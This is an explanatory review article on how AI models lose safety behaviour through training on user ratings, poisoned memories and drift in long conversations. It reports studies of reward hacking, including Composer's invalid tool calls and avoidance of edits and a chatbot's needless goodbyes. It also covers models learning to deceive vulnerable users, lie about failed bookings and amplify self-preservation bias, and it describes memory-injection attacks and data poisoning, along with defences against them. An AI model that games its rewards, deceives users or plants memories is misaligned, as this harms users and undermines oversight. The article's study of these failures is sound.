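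| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The safety score also fell, by a similar amount in both versions trained on hearts. Han and colleagues write in their introduction that the method maintains helpfulness and safety, which is hard to reconcile with their scores. They say elsewhere that safety and hearts were negatively correlated. They do not report how many harmful requests each version answered, so the practical size of the loss is unclear.

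Better measurement of approval would not have solved this, because the reward model was already a good predictor of what users liked. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its scores had a 0.95 correlation with the actual rate of hearts. Only about 0.1% of messages received a heart, so the 28% increase amounted to 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages, while the training that produced it affected every answer.

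The increase in goodbyes was reward hacking. People often send a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The most heavily trained version started ending conversations for no reason, sometimes saying goodbye turn after turn while the user kept replying.

### Two loopholes in Cursor's reward

Cursor's coding model, Composer, learned from programmers' reactions on a much shorter cycle of about five hours. In each cycle, the company collected billions of tokens of interactions with the current version, turned the users' responses into rewards and adjusted the weights. It then tested the new version for serious regressions and released it if it passed.

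Jackson and colleagues report that in an A/B test on Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in the programmer's code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. They give no margin of error. Both measures are also close to the reactions that Cursor trained on, so they are better evidence that the training achieved its immediate goal than that the code was sound.

The first loophole concerned tool calls, the commands with which Composer reads files or runs programs. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call, and Composer began producing invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Suppose a completed task scores +1 and a failed one −1. A real attempt at a task with a 30% chance of success scores 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, while an invalid call gets no score, which is better.

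Jackson and colleagues describe this as something Composer did deliberately, but the rule could produce it without any plan. Training lowers the probability of attempts that fail, and because a model's probabilities must add up to one, the total probability of its other outputs rises. Broken calls could become more likely this way because they were never penalised. Cursor closed the loophole by keeping the broken calls in the data as negative examples. If a broken call scores −1 in the example above, a real attempt at −0.4 is the better choice again.

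The second loophole was harder to spot. Part of Composer's reward depended on its edits, so a bad edit could lower the reward, but a clarifying question, which contained no edit, did not. Composer started asking questions when an edit was risky. Some of these questions were useful, since a programmer's request can be ambiguous. But because of a quirk in the reward formula, the incentive to ask never reversed, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the formula, although Jackson and colleagues do not give the new one.

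Cursor's Tab model should show nothing when the programmer would probably reject its suggestion, so a score of zero for doing nothing suits it. A programmer who gives Composer a task has already asked for the work, so letting Composer avoid it without a penalty teaches the model to avoid work it should do.

### Do real users expose reward hacking?

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk when a model learns from live use, but also harder for it to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users want their work done and complain when it isn't, so each attempted hack in effect becomes a bug report. They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it leads to a better model by definition. That is true, but it is disputed whether the reward does capture what users want.

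*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes fifteen successive versions of a social chatbot built on Meta's Llama 3.1, offers some support for their view. A reward model trained on user conversations preferred the twelfth version's answers to its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for versions that did well. In a live test, however, active users engaged with the chatbot 2.9% less, which showed that the reward model had become a poor guide. The developers have since treated a preference rate above 65% as a warning sign.

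But the developers could see this failure because it reduced the engagement they were trying to increase. By contrast, people in the A/B test of the GPT-4o update came back more often. Even in the example of the clarifying questions, Cursor credits its monitoring for the discovery, not user complaints. It does not say how it found the broken tool calls.

Users can report only the harms they notice. A programmer will soon notice a broken button, but she may miss that an edit has switched off the check that a program is connected to the genuine server. Hillel and colleagues used ratings to teach a model to write this kind of insecure code. Because the program runs, she keeps the edit, and it counts as a success by Cursor's measure. If the model warns her that the shortcut would expose customers' data, she may reply with irritation, which counts against the model. Composer usually got feedback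 within an hour of suggesting an edit, but a security hole can go unnoticed for months, and the customers whose data leaks give Cursor no feedback.

Cursor's argument is therefore reasonable for failures that interrupt the user's work, but much weaker for safety behaviour, because the benefit often goes to other people or is that an accident doesn't happen.

### Harm aimed at a small minority

Harm can also stay hidden because it affects very few users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a controlled experiment on this problem. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a safety-tuned open model, on thumbs up and thumbs down from users simulated by another language model. They used KTO, the same method as in the attack with the invented animal, over several rounds with fresh conversations each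 time.

They set up four situations in which a user might approve of a bad answer:

| Situation | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as returning to drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a ticket with a faulty tool | Hearing that the booking had worked | To lie about it, or talk the user out of the trip |
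| Advice on trying something harmful | Conversations after they had tried it and enjoyed it | To leave out the dangers |
| Political questions | Agreement with their opinions | To agree even with extreme ones |

The model behaved almost entirely well at the start, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. Larger models from Google's Gemma-2 family, with up to 27 billion weights, showed the same pattern.

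At first every simulated user rewarded bad answers, which is unrealistic for the therapy conversations, since many people value being told a hard truth. Williams and colleagues therefore had some simulated therapy users reward encouragement of a harmful wish and the rest reward good advice. Even when only 2% rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from background details in the conversation and to encourage their harmful wishes, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

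Feedback from the other 98% of users does not reliably prevent this, because a language model's answer depends on the whole conversation. Training can raise the probability of a harmful answer for one kind of user and leave it low for another. A sensible user's approval of sensible advice teaches the model how to treat sensible users, but does little to correct how it treats someone who seems dependent on it. Williams and colleagues compare this to a backdoor whose trigger is a type of person, which training creates without anyone planting it.

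Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language mostly failed to detect the change. When only 2% of users rewarded harmful answers, the trained model scored about the same as the original. The tests contained few conversations like those of the susceptible users, so they rarely prompted the behaviour.

The researchers tried two remedies. First, they mixed examples from public safety datasets into the training data, in some runs up to 75% of the total. This reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly but improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so a developer might have believed the problem was solved. Second, they had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, remove conversations it judged harmful before training. This often helped but did not eliminate the harm. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter caught most of the openly harmful conversations, but the model still learned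 harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that remained.

More worryingly, the booking assistant responded to the filter by discouraging people from travelling instead of lying about failed bookings. For instance, it asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather. Both tactics avoided the bad rating that came with admitting an error, but the second was harder for the filter or a customer to recognise as dishonest.

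When Williams and colleagues let the trained therapy model write out its reasoning before answering, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. A developer could easily mistake these explanations for concern, although the researchers caution that such text may not reflect how the model arrives at an answer.

No real people took part in these experiments, and Williams and colleagues call their set-up for advice on harmful actions unrealistic. Their result matters in practice only if some real users approve of answers that are bad for them.

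*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, looking for exchanges that could leave users with false beliefs, or lead them to hand over moral judgements or act against their own values. Severe risks were rare. The most common, the risk of false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs up more often than average.

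Some people sent personal messages that Claude had drafted for them and later regretted it, writing things like "it wasn't me". A thumbs-up given when the draft appeared would not have recorded that regret. Sharma and colleagues also found that a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes scored the riskier response higher, so replacing users' ratings with such a model would not remove the problem.

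The study mostly measured the potential for harm, because the researchers could rarely see what happened after a conversation ended. People who rate answers may also differ from those who don't. The study does show that real users give the kind of approval Williams and colleagues simulated, but it doesn't show that these ratings made Claude worse.

### When a good answer carries a bad habit

Users can reinforce a model's harmful habit, even one they dislike, if it tends to come with better answers, because a comparison between two answers records which one a person preferred but not why. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, call this "alignment tampering" because the model's own answers distort the preference data from which it then learns. Despite the name, the model doesn't need to have any intentions for this to happen.

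In one experiment, researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model to give two kinds of answer to prompts containing "can you". Good answers included the keyword "AI", whether or not it was relevant, and poor answers did not. GPT-4.1 then ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. When two answers were otherwise similar, it preferred the one without the keyword 79.4% of the time. But because the better answers contained the keyword, it appeared only in the winning answer in 41.21% of the resulting pairs and only in the losing answer in 0.12%. Human raters produced a similar imbalance.

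Training on these preferences raised the share of answers mentioning "AI" from 19% to 100%. Answer quality rose too, so a developer watching only the quality score would have thought the training had succeeded. When a reward model picked the best of several answers, the same procedure increased nine more serious biases, including sexism, promotion of a brand and a tendency to promote the model's own continued existence. Even a small difference in quality between biased and unbiased answers produced the amplification, which disappeared only when they were about equally good.

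The problem occurred even when the reward models had no bias toward the keyword. Hahm and colleagues used four outside reward models that all preferred answers without the keyword "AI" when the content was otherwise similar. When these models picked the best of several answers, they still chose more answers containing "AI", because those answers were better than the others.

The bias could also pass from one model to another through the preference data. Two models that had never learned to link the keyword with quality mentioned "AI" more often after training with reward models built on the distorted preferences. One model's rate rose from 10.0% to 21.4%. A service that uses ratings of its current model to train the next could pass on unwanted behavior in the same way. Even when distorted pairs made up just 5% of the preference data, they amplified the bias about as much as the original data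 set had.

With the remedies they tested, reducing the bias meant improving the answers less. Two reward models designed to resist reward hacking kept the keyword to at most 59% and 67% of answers, but the trained models' answers beat the original model's only 64% and 70% of the time. With a third, the trained model's answers won more than 90% of comparisons, but the keyword spread to every answer. Collecting fresh preferences over five rounds eventually suppressed the bias, because by then both answers in most new pairs contained the keyword and the comparison no longer favoured it, but quality was also improving more slowly by that stage.

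Hahm and colleagues deliberately built the link between quality and bias into their model, and they leave open whether ordinary training produces such links. Meta's case suggests that it can produce at least trivial ones, because the chatbot learned the connection between saying goodbye and receiving a heart without anyone planting it. For safety, the more troubling case would be a model whose most fluent and useful answers also tended to leave out warnings. Users could choose those answers for good reasons, and each round of training would make the warnings rarer.

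## Can safety behaviour be lost when the weights never change?

A model with frozen weights can still lose safety behaviour, because its answers also depend on the conversation so far and any stored memories. A bad memory can affect the model for longer than a bad conversation, because it can return in every later session.

### Drift within one conversation

According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short, common exchanges, and parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but many messages later it may give an answer that goes against its safeguards. OpenAI gave no figures for how often this happened.

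OpenAI's later figures are hard to compare. The Decoder reports that, according to OpenAI, an updated GPT-5 was over 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that new work improved safe responses in long conversations by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases, and by 16% in cases where a user might harm others. OpenAI does not give the starting rates, but a score of 95% cannot rise by half, so the later test must have used harder cases.

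Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a cause inside three openly available models with 27 to 70 billion weights. As a model writes, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word. The researchers had the models play 275 characters, including a consultant, a jester and a ghost, and recorded the average activations for each one. They subtracted the average across the characters from the average for the model's normal manner. The difference is a direction in the space of activations, which they call the assistant axis. A model's position along it roughly measures how closely the model keeps to the helpful role its developer trained.

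Other language models then played the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. During coding and writing help, the three models stayed near the assistant end of the axis. They moved well away from it in therapy-style conversations and discussions of AI consciousness, although the simulated users weren't attempting a jailbreak. In a separate test, the researchers had a model play a character for one turn and then sent it a harmful request. Models near the assistant end very rarely complied, while those further away complied more often, to a degree that depended on the character. The angel and demon characters were about equally far from the assistant end, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

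The measurements only partly support the idea, suggested by the word "drift", that a long conversation gradually wears a model down. The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. In one conversation, a jailbreak made a model play a broker of insider information. After the user asked for several ordinary explanations, the model returned to its normal range, and it refused to help with a fake passport in half of the repeated runs. Long conversations may therefore be risky largely because of what users come to say in them, although earlier turns also shape what users say next.

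To limit drift, Lu and colleagues set a floor under the model's position on the axis, a method they call activation capping. If *h* is the list of activations at one layer, *v* is the axis and τ is the floor, the program makes this change at every word:

*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − τ, 0)

⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the current position. Suppose *v* has length 1 and the floor is 5. If the position is 3, the minimum is −2, so the program adds 2*v* and the position becomes 5. If the position is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. The researchers set the floor at about the assistant's typical position and applied it to 8 layers of one model and 16 of another.

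Capping reduced harmful answers to 1,100 persona jailbreaks by nearly 60%, though Anthropic gives the figure as "roughly 50%" in its summary of the work. The models did no worse on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Without capping, the jailbreaks worked 65% to 89% of the time, so about 26% to 35% would still work after a 60% reduction. The researchers chose the settings using these same tests, so the results are probably better than they would be on new ones. None of the models was among the most capable of its time, and Lu and colleagues describe using the method in a real product as an open challenge.

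Capping acts within a single conversation, but some risks only become visible across several. To address these, OpenAI added "safety summaries", which are short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. The system keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern. In the company's tests on GPT-5.5 Instant, the new measures improved safe responses across conversations by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others. Stored text can therefore support safety behaviour as well as undermine it, depending on who wrote it and how the system uses it.

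### From a web page to later advice

Microsoft (2026) describes how a company can plant a memory in a stranger's assistant. The company puts a "Summarize with AI" button on its blog. Clicking it opens the reader's own assistant with a prompt already filled in, which asks for a summary of the page and tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant complies, it saves this as a fact. When the reader asks weeks later which supplier to use, the system adds the saved fact to the question, and the model treats it as the reader's own preference. In Microsoft's hypothetical case, a finance chief commits millions to an invented cloud company called Relecloud.

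The attacker in this case doesn't need an account, ratings or access to training. The reader delivers the instruction in their own session by clicking.

Companies are already trying this. Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers looked at AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and legal services. All 31 were real businesses, and one sold security products. Free software for building such buttons is advertised as a way to help websites "build presence in AI memory".

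However, Microsoft counted only attempts, so its figures do not show how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the instruction or whether anyone received worse advice. Microsoft notes that success varied between assistants and over time, and that in multiple cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier.

An advertising line stored in an assistant's memory can keep it from warning a user about a risk. Microsoft gives the example of a business owner who asks whether to invest the company's reserves in cryptocurrency. An assistant that remembers a crypto platform as the best choice for investments might play down the risk, and the owner couldn't tell that a warning was missing. An assistant that trusts a website can also end up trusting the comments beneath its articles, where anyone can write instructions for an AI to read.

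### How often does memory poisoning work?

Some agents keep one memory for all their users, so one user can directly affect another. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested an attack called MINJA, in which an ordinary user plants false records just by sending queries. On average, the attack planted its records 98.2% of the time and made the agent follow the false reasoning 76.8% of the time. In the medical version, a question about one patient led the agent to use another patient's data.

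The attack depends on memory shared between users, which is more likely in a hospital's agent than in a personal chatbot. Dong and colleagues cite ChatGPT's "Improve the model for everyone" setting as an example of shared memory, but that setting concerns training and does not let one account read another's memories.

Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* that the original tests were idealised because the agent had so little in its memory. They repeated the attack on a medical agent, first with an empty memory and then with six correct records, two of them about the targeted patient. The attack's success rate fell from 62% to about 7% with GPT-4o-mini, and from 53% to zero with Llama-3.1-8B. The Llama agent still accepted the planted instruction nearly every time, but its answers copied the pattern of the correct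 records.

This protection weakened when the agent read ten memories for each question instead of three. The attack then succeeded 38% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 27% on Llama. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues expect the millions of records in a real hospital to make the attack very difficult. But they tested only one pair of patients and one question, and a newly admitted patient would have few correct records to outweigh the false ones.

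In *MemPoison* (2026), a benchmark covering ten agents, poisoned memories shifted 55% to 67% of responses toward the attacker's goal when no defence was in place. The same agents were right 91% to 97% of the time with clean memory, so a test of ordinary performance would not have revealed the weakness. Memories from tools or other agents caused more corruption than those from a user's own messages.

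Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) found in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* that agents designed to write and retrieve memories more aggressively are easier to exploit. Makers of assistants therefore face a trade-off, because a system that readily saves and recalls what its user wants will also do so for an attacker. The paper also found that existing defences against prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, do not cover memory poisoning. Such a defence may let through a sentence that seems harmless when the model first reads it but could cause harm later as a saved fact.

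### When an agent's own notes weaken its refusals

An agent can do similar damage to itself without an attacker. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent work on real software bugs for three rounds. The agent was built on Qwen3-Coder, a model with 480 billion weights, and after each round it condensed its experience into strategies for later use. The researchers then asked it to write harmful code. It refused 99.4% of the requests without the stored strategies and 54.4% with them. The share of requests that produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The other 25% of responses given with the strategies neither refused nor produced harmful code.

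Shao and colleagues suspect that agents rely too much on past experience without reflecting on whether it applies. A strategy such as "keep going until the code runs" would be good advice for fixing a bug but not for responding to a request for malware. But the experiment compared an agent that had strategies with one that had no memory, so it can't separate the effect of what the strategies recommended from the effect of adding a block of coding advice to the prompt.

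Ratings can also mislead an agent through its memory, much as thumbs-up data may have misled GPT-4o during training. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each contained a history of actions and the feedback on them, followed by a new request. In one of their examples, a service agent that has learned to associate refunds with good feedback offers them to customers who haven't asked. In another, a medical agent offers a person with a gunshot wound only reassurance and a suggestion to breathe deeply.

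In more than 60% of these cases, leading models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated what had scored well before, against the interests of the user or the business. Without memory, none of the models did this. The researchers call it deployment-time reward hacking, since the agent seeks a high score without any training. They wrote the histories to expose this weakness, so the 60% figure is not an estimate of how often a working agent would do this.

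They also ran a simulation in which the agent built up its own history. A service agent based on Qwen2.5-72B dealt with simulated customers for 100 rounds, and they tested it every ten rounds. Its safety was stable at first and collapsed at round 60. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund some time after round 50, received a high rating, and from then on linked refunds to high ratings.

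Training changed safety more gradually. Shao and colleagues also studied Absolute Zero, a method in which a model invents coding tasks, tries to solve them and adjusts its weights based on the results. Safety declined in every model they tested, even when the self-made training data contained nothing openly harmful, and the decline was steady over 200 training steps. SEAgent, an agent that operates a computer and trains on its own failures, stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing websites. Regular testing has a reasonable chance of catching a steady decline, but a single bad memory can change an agent's behaviour between two tests.

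Agents that write their own tools can also cause harm when they reuse them. In 25 test cases, the agent first built a tool for a harmless task and then faced a similar task where security might matter. Across eight models, an average of 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely, either because the tool had a flaw or because the agent used a sound tool carelessly. In a separate example, an agent made a tool for removing names and phone numbers from customer records and later used it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postcodes, which someone could use to identify the patients.

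An automatic optimiser made a coding agent less safe by changing its workflow so that it wrote three answers and then combined them or chose one. The final step could favour the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request might also be the most dangerous, although the workflow looked harmless. The success rate of harmful requests rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

Shao and colleagues tested several remedies, most of them a sentence or two of extra instruction:

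| Source of the problem | Remedy | What they measured | Originally | After the change | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored coding strategies | Tell the agent to treat memories as references, not rules | Harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Remembered feedback | The same instruction | Unsafe responses | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Self-training | Further safety training | Safe responses | Above 62.75% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
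| Rearranged workflow | A safety instruction at the final step | Harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Code from the internet | Tell the agent to check for danger first | Malicious code refused by Qwen3-235B | Not applicable | 7.28% | 69.0% |

No remedy restored safety behaviour to its original level in the four cases that had one. Telling the coding agent to treat memories as references recovered 12.5 of the 45 percentage points it had lost. The instruction about outside code had the largest effect, but Qwen3-235B still accepted almost a third of the malicious projects. These percentages don't show whether the remedies caused over-refusal, where an agent turns down harmless work.

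### Guards on memory writes

It would be better to stop bad memories from reaching the model, for example by having a model judge each proposed entry before the system saves it. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues gave every entry a trust score from 0 to 1 and kept only those that scored highly. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the system rejected all 23 proposed entries, including harmless ones, so the memory stayed empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 entries, all with perfect scores, but 54 of the 82 were poisoned. The design even let the system compare the agent's answers with known correct ones, which a working agent would not usually have.

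*MemPoison* reported better results for a defence of this kind, called memory sanitisation. It left 27% of responses corrupted overall while keeping accuracy on clean tasks at 93%. The corruption rate rose from 8% at the lowest of three difficulty levels to 37% at the highest.

Recording where an entry came from avoids having to judge it by its wording alone. Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, found that a false claim could earn a reliability score of 0.96 simply by sounding confident. Singh's remedy takes the lower of two scores, one for the source and one for the content:

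reliability = min(source, content)

For instance, if unknown web pages can score at most 0.2, a confident claim from such a page gets 0.2 instead of 0.96. When Singh flooded the memory with false entries, the attack succeeded 0% of the time against this rule and 100% against simple memory systems.

The system has to keep track of the source even when the agent rewrites the text. Suppose an agent reads a web page that contains a false claim and repeats the claim in a saved summary. If the system records the agent as the source, it will treat the claim as if it were as reliable as the agent. Singh describes the tracking that would prevent this but did not build it, so the 0% result depends on the assumption that every entry has the right label. Recording sources would also have done little to protect the agents that Shao and colleagues studied, because the coding agent really had written its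 own strategies and the service agent's high rating really had come from the customer it was serving.

User confirmation means asking a person before saving anything. It should work fairly well against the "Summarize with AI" button, because a reader who wanted a summary would see a request to remember a company. It would work less well for the refund agent, since a customer has little reason to object to a note that customers like refunds. If people see too many requests, they may also start approving them without reading them. Microsoft lists users' control over their saved memories among its protections but gives no figures for how much it helps.

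Quarantine keeps a new entry separate so that it cannot affect answers until it passes further checks. Chen and colleagues list quarantine as one possible outcome for a proposed update, along with committing, revising or ignoring it. The delay would give the business time to notice that a highly rated refund was a mistake, but it would not help if the later check was as easy to fool as Gemini was in the trust-score test. There seem to be no published measurements of how well user confirmation or quarantine works against poisoned memories.

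Expiry reduces the influence of old entries. Singh's system stores each belief as a probability, which moves toward uncertainty if nothing confirms it:

*p*(*t*) = λ^*t* · *p*(0) + (1 − λ^*t*) / *n*

Here *n* is the number of possible answers, *t* is the time since the last update, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly the belief fades. With two possible answers and λ at 0.9 per day, a belief held with 90% confidence falls to about 69% after a week. True beliefs fade just as quickly, and an attacker can restore a false one by planting it again. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues also lowered trust scores with age, but their poisoned entries started with perfect scores, and in their simulation the usual threshold would have filtered out none of them.

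A system can also store a text without letting it influence what the agent does. Chen and colleagues distinguish permission to store an item from "activation authority", which is permission for the stored item to affect a later decision. Under this rule, an assistant could record that a blog calls itself a trusted source, and could repeat that as the blog's own claim, but could not use it to rank suppliers.

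The instruction to treat memories as references is a weak version of this rule, because it works only if the model follows it. In the coding experiment, it reduced the success rate of harmful requests from 20.6% to 13.1%. Software outside the model can enforce a stricter version, for example by refusing to let text from memory fill in the recipient of a payment. This approach suits actions with definite inputs, but it is much harder to apply to advice, where a memory might affect only the tone of an answer or which risks it mentions.

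### What happens to a bad memory's descendants?

Deleting a bad memory does not undo what an agent has already made from it. Suppose the refund agent turns its note about ratings into a general rule for keeping customers happy, adds the rule to its workflow and shares it with other agents. Deleting the note leaves the rule in the workflow and with the other agents. The rule may not mention refunds, so a person trying to remove it would first have to know that it came from the note.

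Chen and colleagues assembled 683 papers for their survey and found that the research concentrates on admitting memories, retrieving them and containing harm where it appears. They found little evidence on repairing what an agent has derived from a bad memory, or on whether the agent remains safe once it starts learning again. Part of the reason is that one success is enough to show that an attack works, but to show recovery, researchers have to check every place where the bad influence might reappear. If they measure only whether a defence blocked an attack, they can't tell whether it removed the cause or only stopped one instance.

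To test recovery, researchers would have to delete the planted entry, let the agent keep working and saving new memories, and see whether the old behaviour came back. Deleting the entries derived from it as well requires a record of which entries came from which. Singh cites a memory system by Ouyang and Hou that keeps such a record. For a service like ChatGPT, the record would also have to cover training data, because saved memories can end up there.

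## Can hostile lessons be filtered out before training?

Bad lessons are hard to remove once a system has learned them, so developers try to keep them out of the training data. Makers of spam filters faced this problem long before ChatGPT, because a spam filter learns from email that strangers send.

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a filter that learns which words are typical of spam and which of legitimate email. They wrote spam containing tens of thousands of everyday words. After training on these messages, the filter treated the words as signs of spam. When the attack messages made up 1% of the training data, one version made the filter misjudge 36% of legitimate email.

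Their defence, called Reject On Negative Impact, rejects a message if learning from it makes the filter worse. To measure this, the researchers drew 20 training messages and 50 test messages at random, trained the filter with and without the new message, and counted how many more mistakes it made with the message included. They averaged the results over five random draws. Every attack message reduced the number of legitimate emails the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. A threshold between these figures caught all the attack messages and rejected none of the ordinary spam.

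Reject On Negative Impact failed against a more focused attack. Suppose a contractor wants to stop a customer from seeing a rival's bid. He sends the customer spam that mentions the rival's name, products and staff, so that the filter learns to associate those words with spam. In the tests, an attacker who guessed 30% of the words in the target emails could change how the filter classified 60% of them. The defence could not tell this spam from ordinary spam, because the damage would appear only when the bid arrived, and the test messages included nothing like it. A backdoor in a language model, like the one Rando and Tramèr planted, could escape detection for the same reason.

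The method also takes a lot of computation, because each message requires up to ten training runs. Each run is quick for SpamBayes, which mostly counts words, but checking 10,000 ratings for a language model would take up to 100,000 rounds of fine-tuning. Many of the results would also be meaningless, because one email among 21 visibly affects a spam filter, but the effect of one rating among thousands would be lost in the random differences between training runs. A developer can avoid the repeated training by estimating an example's effect from the direction in which it would push the weights.

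### Judging the user as well as the rating

People who deliberately give one false rating often give more, so an account's history can reveal dishonesty that a single rating does not. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues at Meta, 2022) tested this idea with a benchmark called SafetyMix. The paper was apparently the first to study directly how a model can learn from a mixture of helpful users and "trolls".

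The researchers trained a small classifier to label short texts as safe or unsafe. Each training set had 200 texts from about 20 simulated users. Half the users were helpers, who labelled ordinary text correctly, and the other half were trolls. People had written the texts, but the researchers added the false labels themselves, so they knew which labels a good filter should catch.

To find suspicious labels, researchers divided the data into several parts, trained a model on all but one, and used it to predict the labels in the part left out. They repeated this for every part. One filter removed each example whose label differed from the prediction. A second filter first removed every user whose labels differed from the predictions too often, then removed the remaining users' suspicious examples.

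The table gives the classifier's error rate after training, averaged over safe and unsafe text so that guessing would score about 50%. For the last column, the researchers removed all the false labels, which they could do because they knew which labels were false.

| Type of troll | What they supplied | No filter | Filter by example | Filter by user and example | Perfect filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
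| None | Helpers only | 4% | 5% | 5% | 4% |
| Ordinary | Ordinary text, 80% of labels reversed | 31% | 19% | 12% | 8% |
| Master | Text that is hard to judge, 80% of labels reversed | 29% | 18% | 11% | 5% |
| Lazy | Ordinary text, 80% of labels random | 16% | 8% | 8% | 6% |
| Safe | Mixed text, all marked safe | 21% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| Unsafe | Mixed text, all marked unsafe | 22% | 21% | 10% | 5% |
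| Gaslight | Disguised unsafe text, all marked safe | 21% | 31% | 28% | 5% |

Judging both the user and the example worked best against most trolls. Removing whole users alone lowered the error only to 23% for ordinary trolls, because even trolls label some texts correctly and the classifier had few texts to learn from. The combined filter found 83% of the ordinary trolls' bad examples, but 46% of what it removed was good data.

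Against gaslight trolls, both filters made the classifier worse than using no filter. The filter compares each label with what the rest of the data suggests, so the rest of the data must be mostly right. This holds with ordinary trolls, because helpers label everything correctly and trolls get 20% right, which makes about 60% of all labels correct. Gaslight trolls supply disguised unsafe text, for example text without swear words, and helpers supply nothing similar. Every label on such text is therefore "safe", and a model trained on some of it will label the rest safe too. The model may also label a text safe when a helper has correctly marked it unsafe, and the filter then removes the helper's label. When the filter judged examples alone, it found only 12% of the gaslight trolls' examples, and 71% of what it removed was good data.

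This explanation is incomplete. Ju and colleagues report that when they removed only whole users, they discarded no good examples and caught 63% of the gaslight trolls' examples, yet the error still rose to 38%. They suggest that the disguised text and the lopsided labels may together be part of the problem, and leave the question for future research.

The woman who claims to be a licensed security tester would be hard to catch for a similar reason, since a filter would have few honest ratings to compare with hers. SafetyMix is a very small test, though, and trolls are unlikely to make up half the users of a real service. If a developer had its own correctly labelled examples of disguised requests, the filter could compare the woman's ratings with those.

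Ju and colleagues also tried a softer rule that combines the two kinds of evidence in one score:

score = α · (trust in this example) + (1 − α) · (average trust in the user's other examples)

Trust in an example is the probability that the checking model assigns to the user's label. The example's score combines its own trust, weighted by α, with the average trust of the user's other examples. With α at 0.5, an example with a trust of 0.6 scores 0.4 if the user's other examples average 0.2, and 0.75 if they average 0.9. A developer who removes everything scoring below 0.5 would remove the first user's example and keep the second's.

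An attacker can exploit this rule by building a good record. If her other ratings average 0.9, even a rating with a trust of 0.1 scores 0.5 and gets through. She can rate recipes and holiday plans honestly for weeks and save her false ratings for the subject she cares about.

### What BlenderBot 3 learned from the public

Meta opened BlenderBot 3, a chatbot with 175 billion weights, to adults in the United States in August 2022, which allowed it to study real users. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) planned in *BlenderBot 3* to retrain the chatbot on users' conversations in large batches rather than continuously. They mentioned Microsoft's Tay as an example of what hostile users can do.

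Ju and colleagues had paid workers judge 527 messages that people had sent to the bot. The workers considered 31% of the messages poor, and 42% of the poor ones rude or inappropriate. As before, taking a person's other messages into account identified the bad ones more accurately than judging each message alone. However, the study tested only the detection of bad messages and did not involve ratings.

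Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, later studied 94,428 thumbs up and thumbs down from the same chatbot. They classed about 30% of users as adversarial or abusive, but most of these users' ratings seemed sincere. Paid workers agreed with 81% of the thumbs up given in hostile conversations, compared with 92% in ordinary ones. A developer who discards every rude user's ratings would therefore lose a lot of good data.

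Well-meaning users were unreliable too. When users marked a reply as inappropriate, the paid workers thought it was good 46% of the time. A filter that flags ratings at odds with other people's judgement will therefore catch many honest ones.

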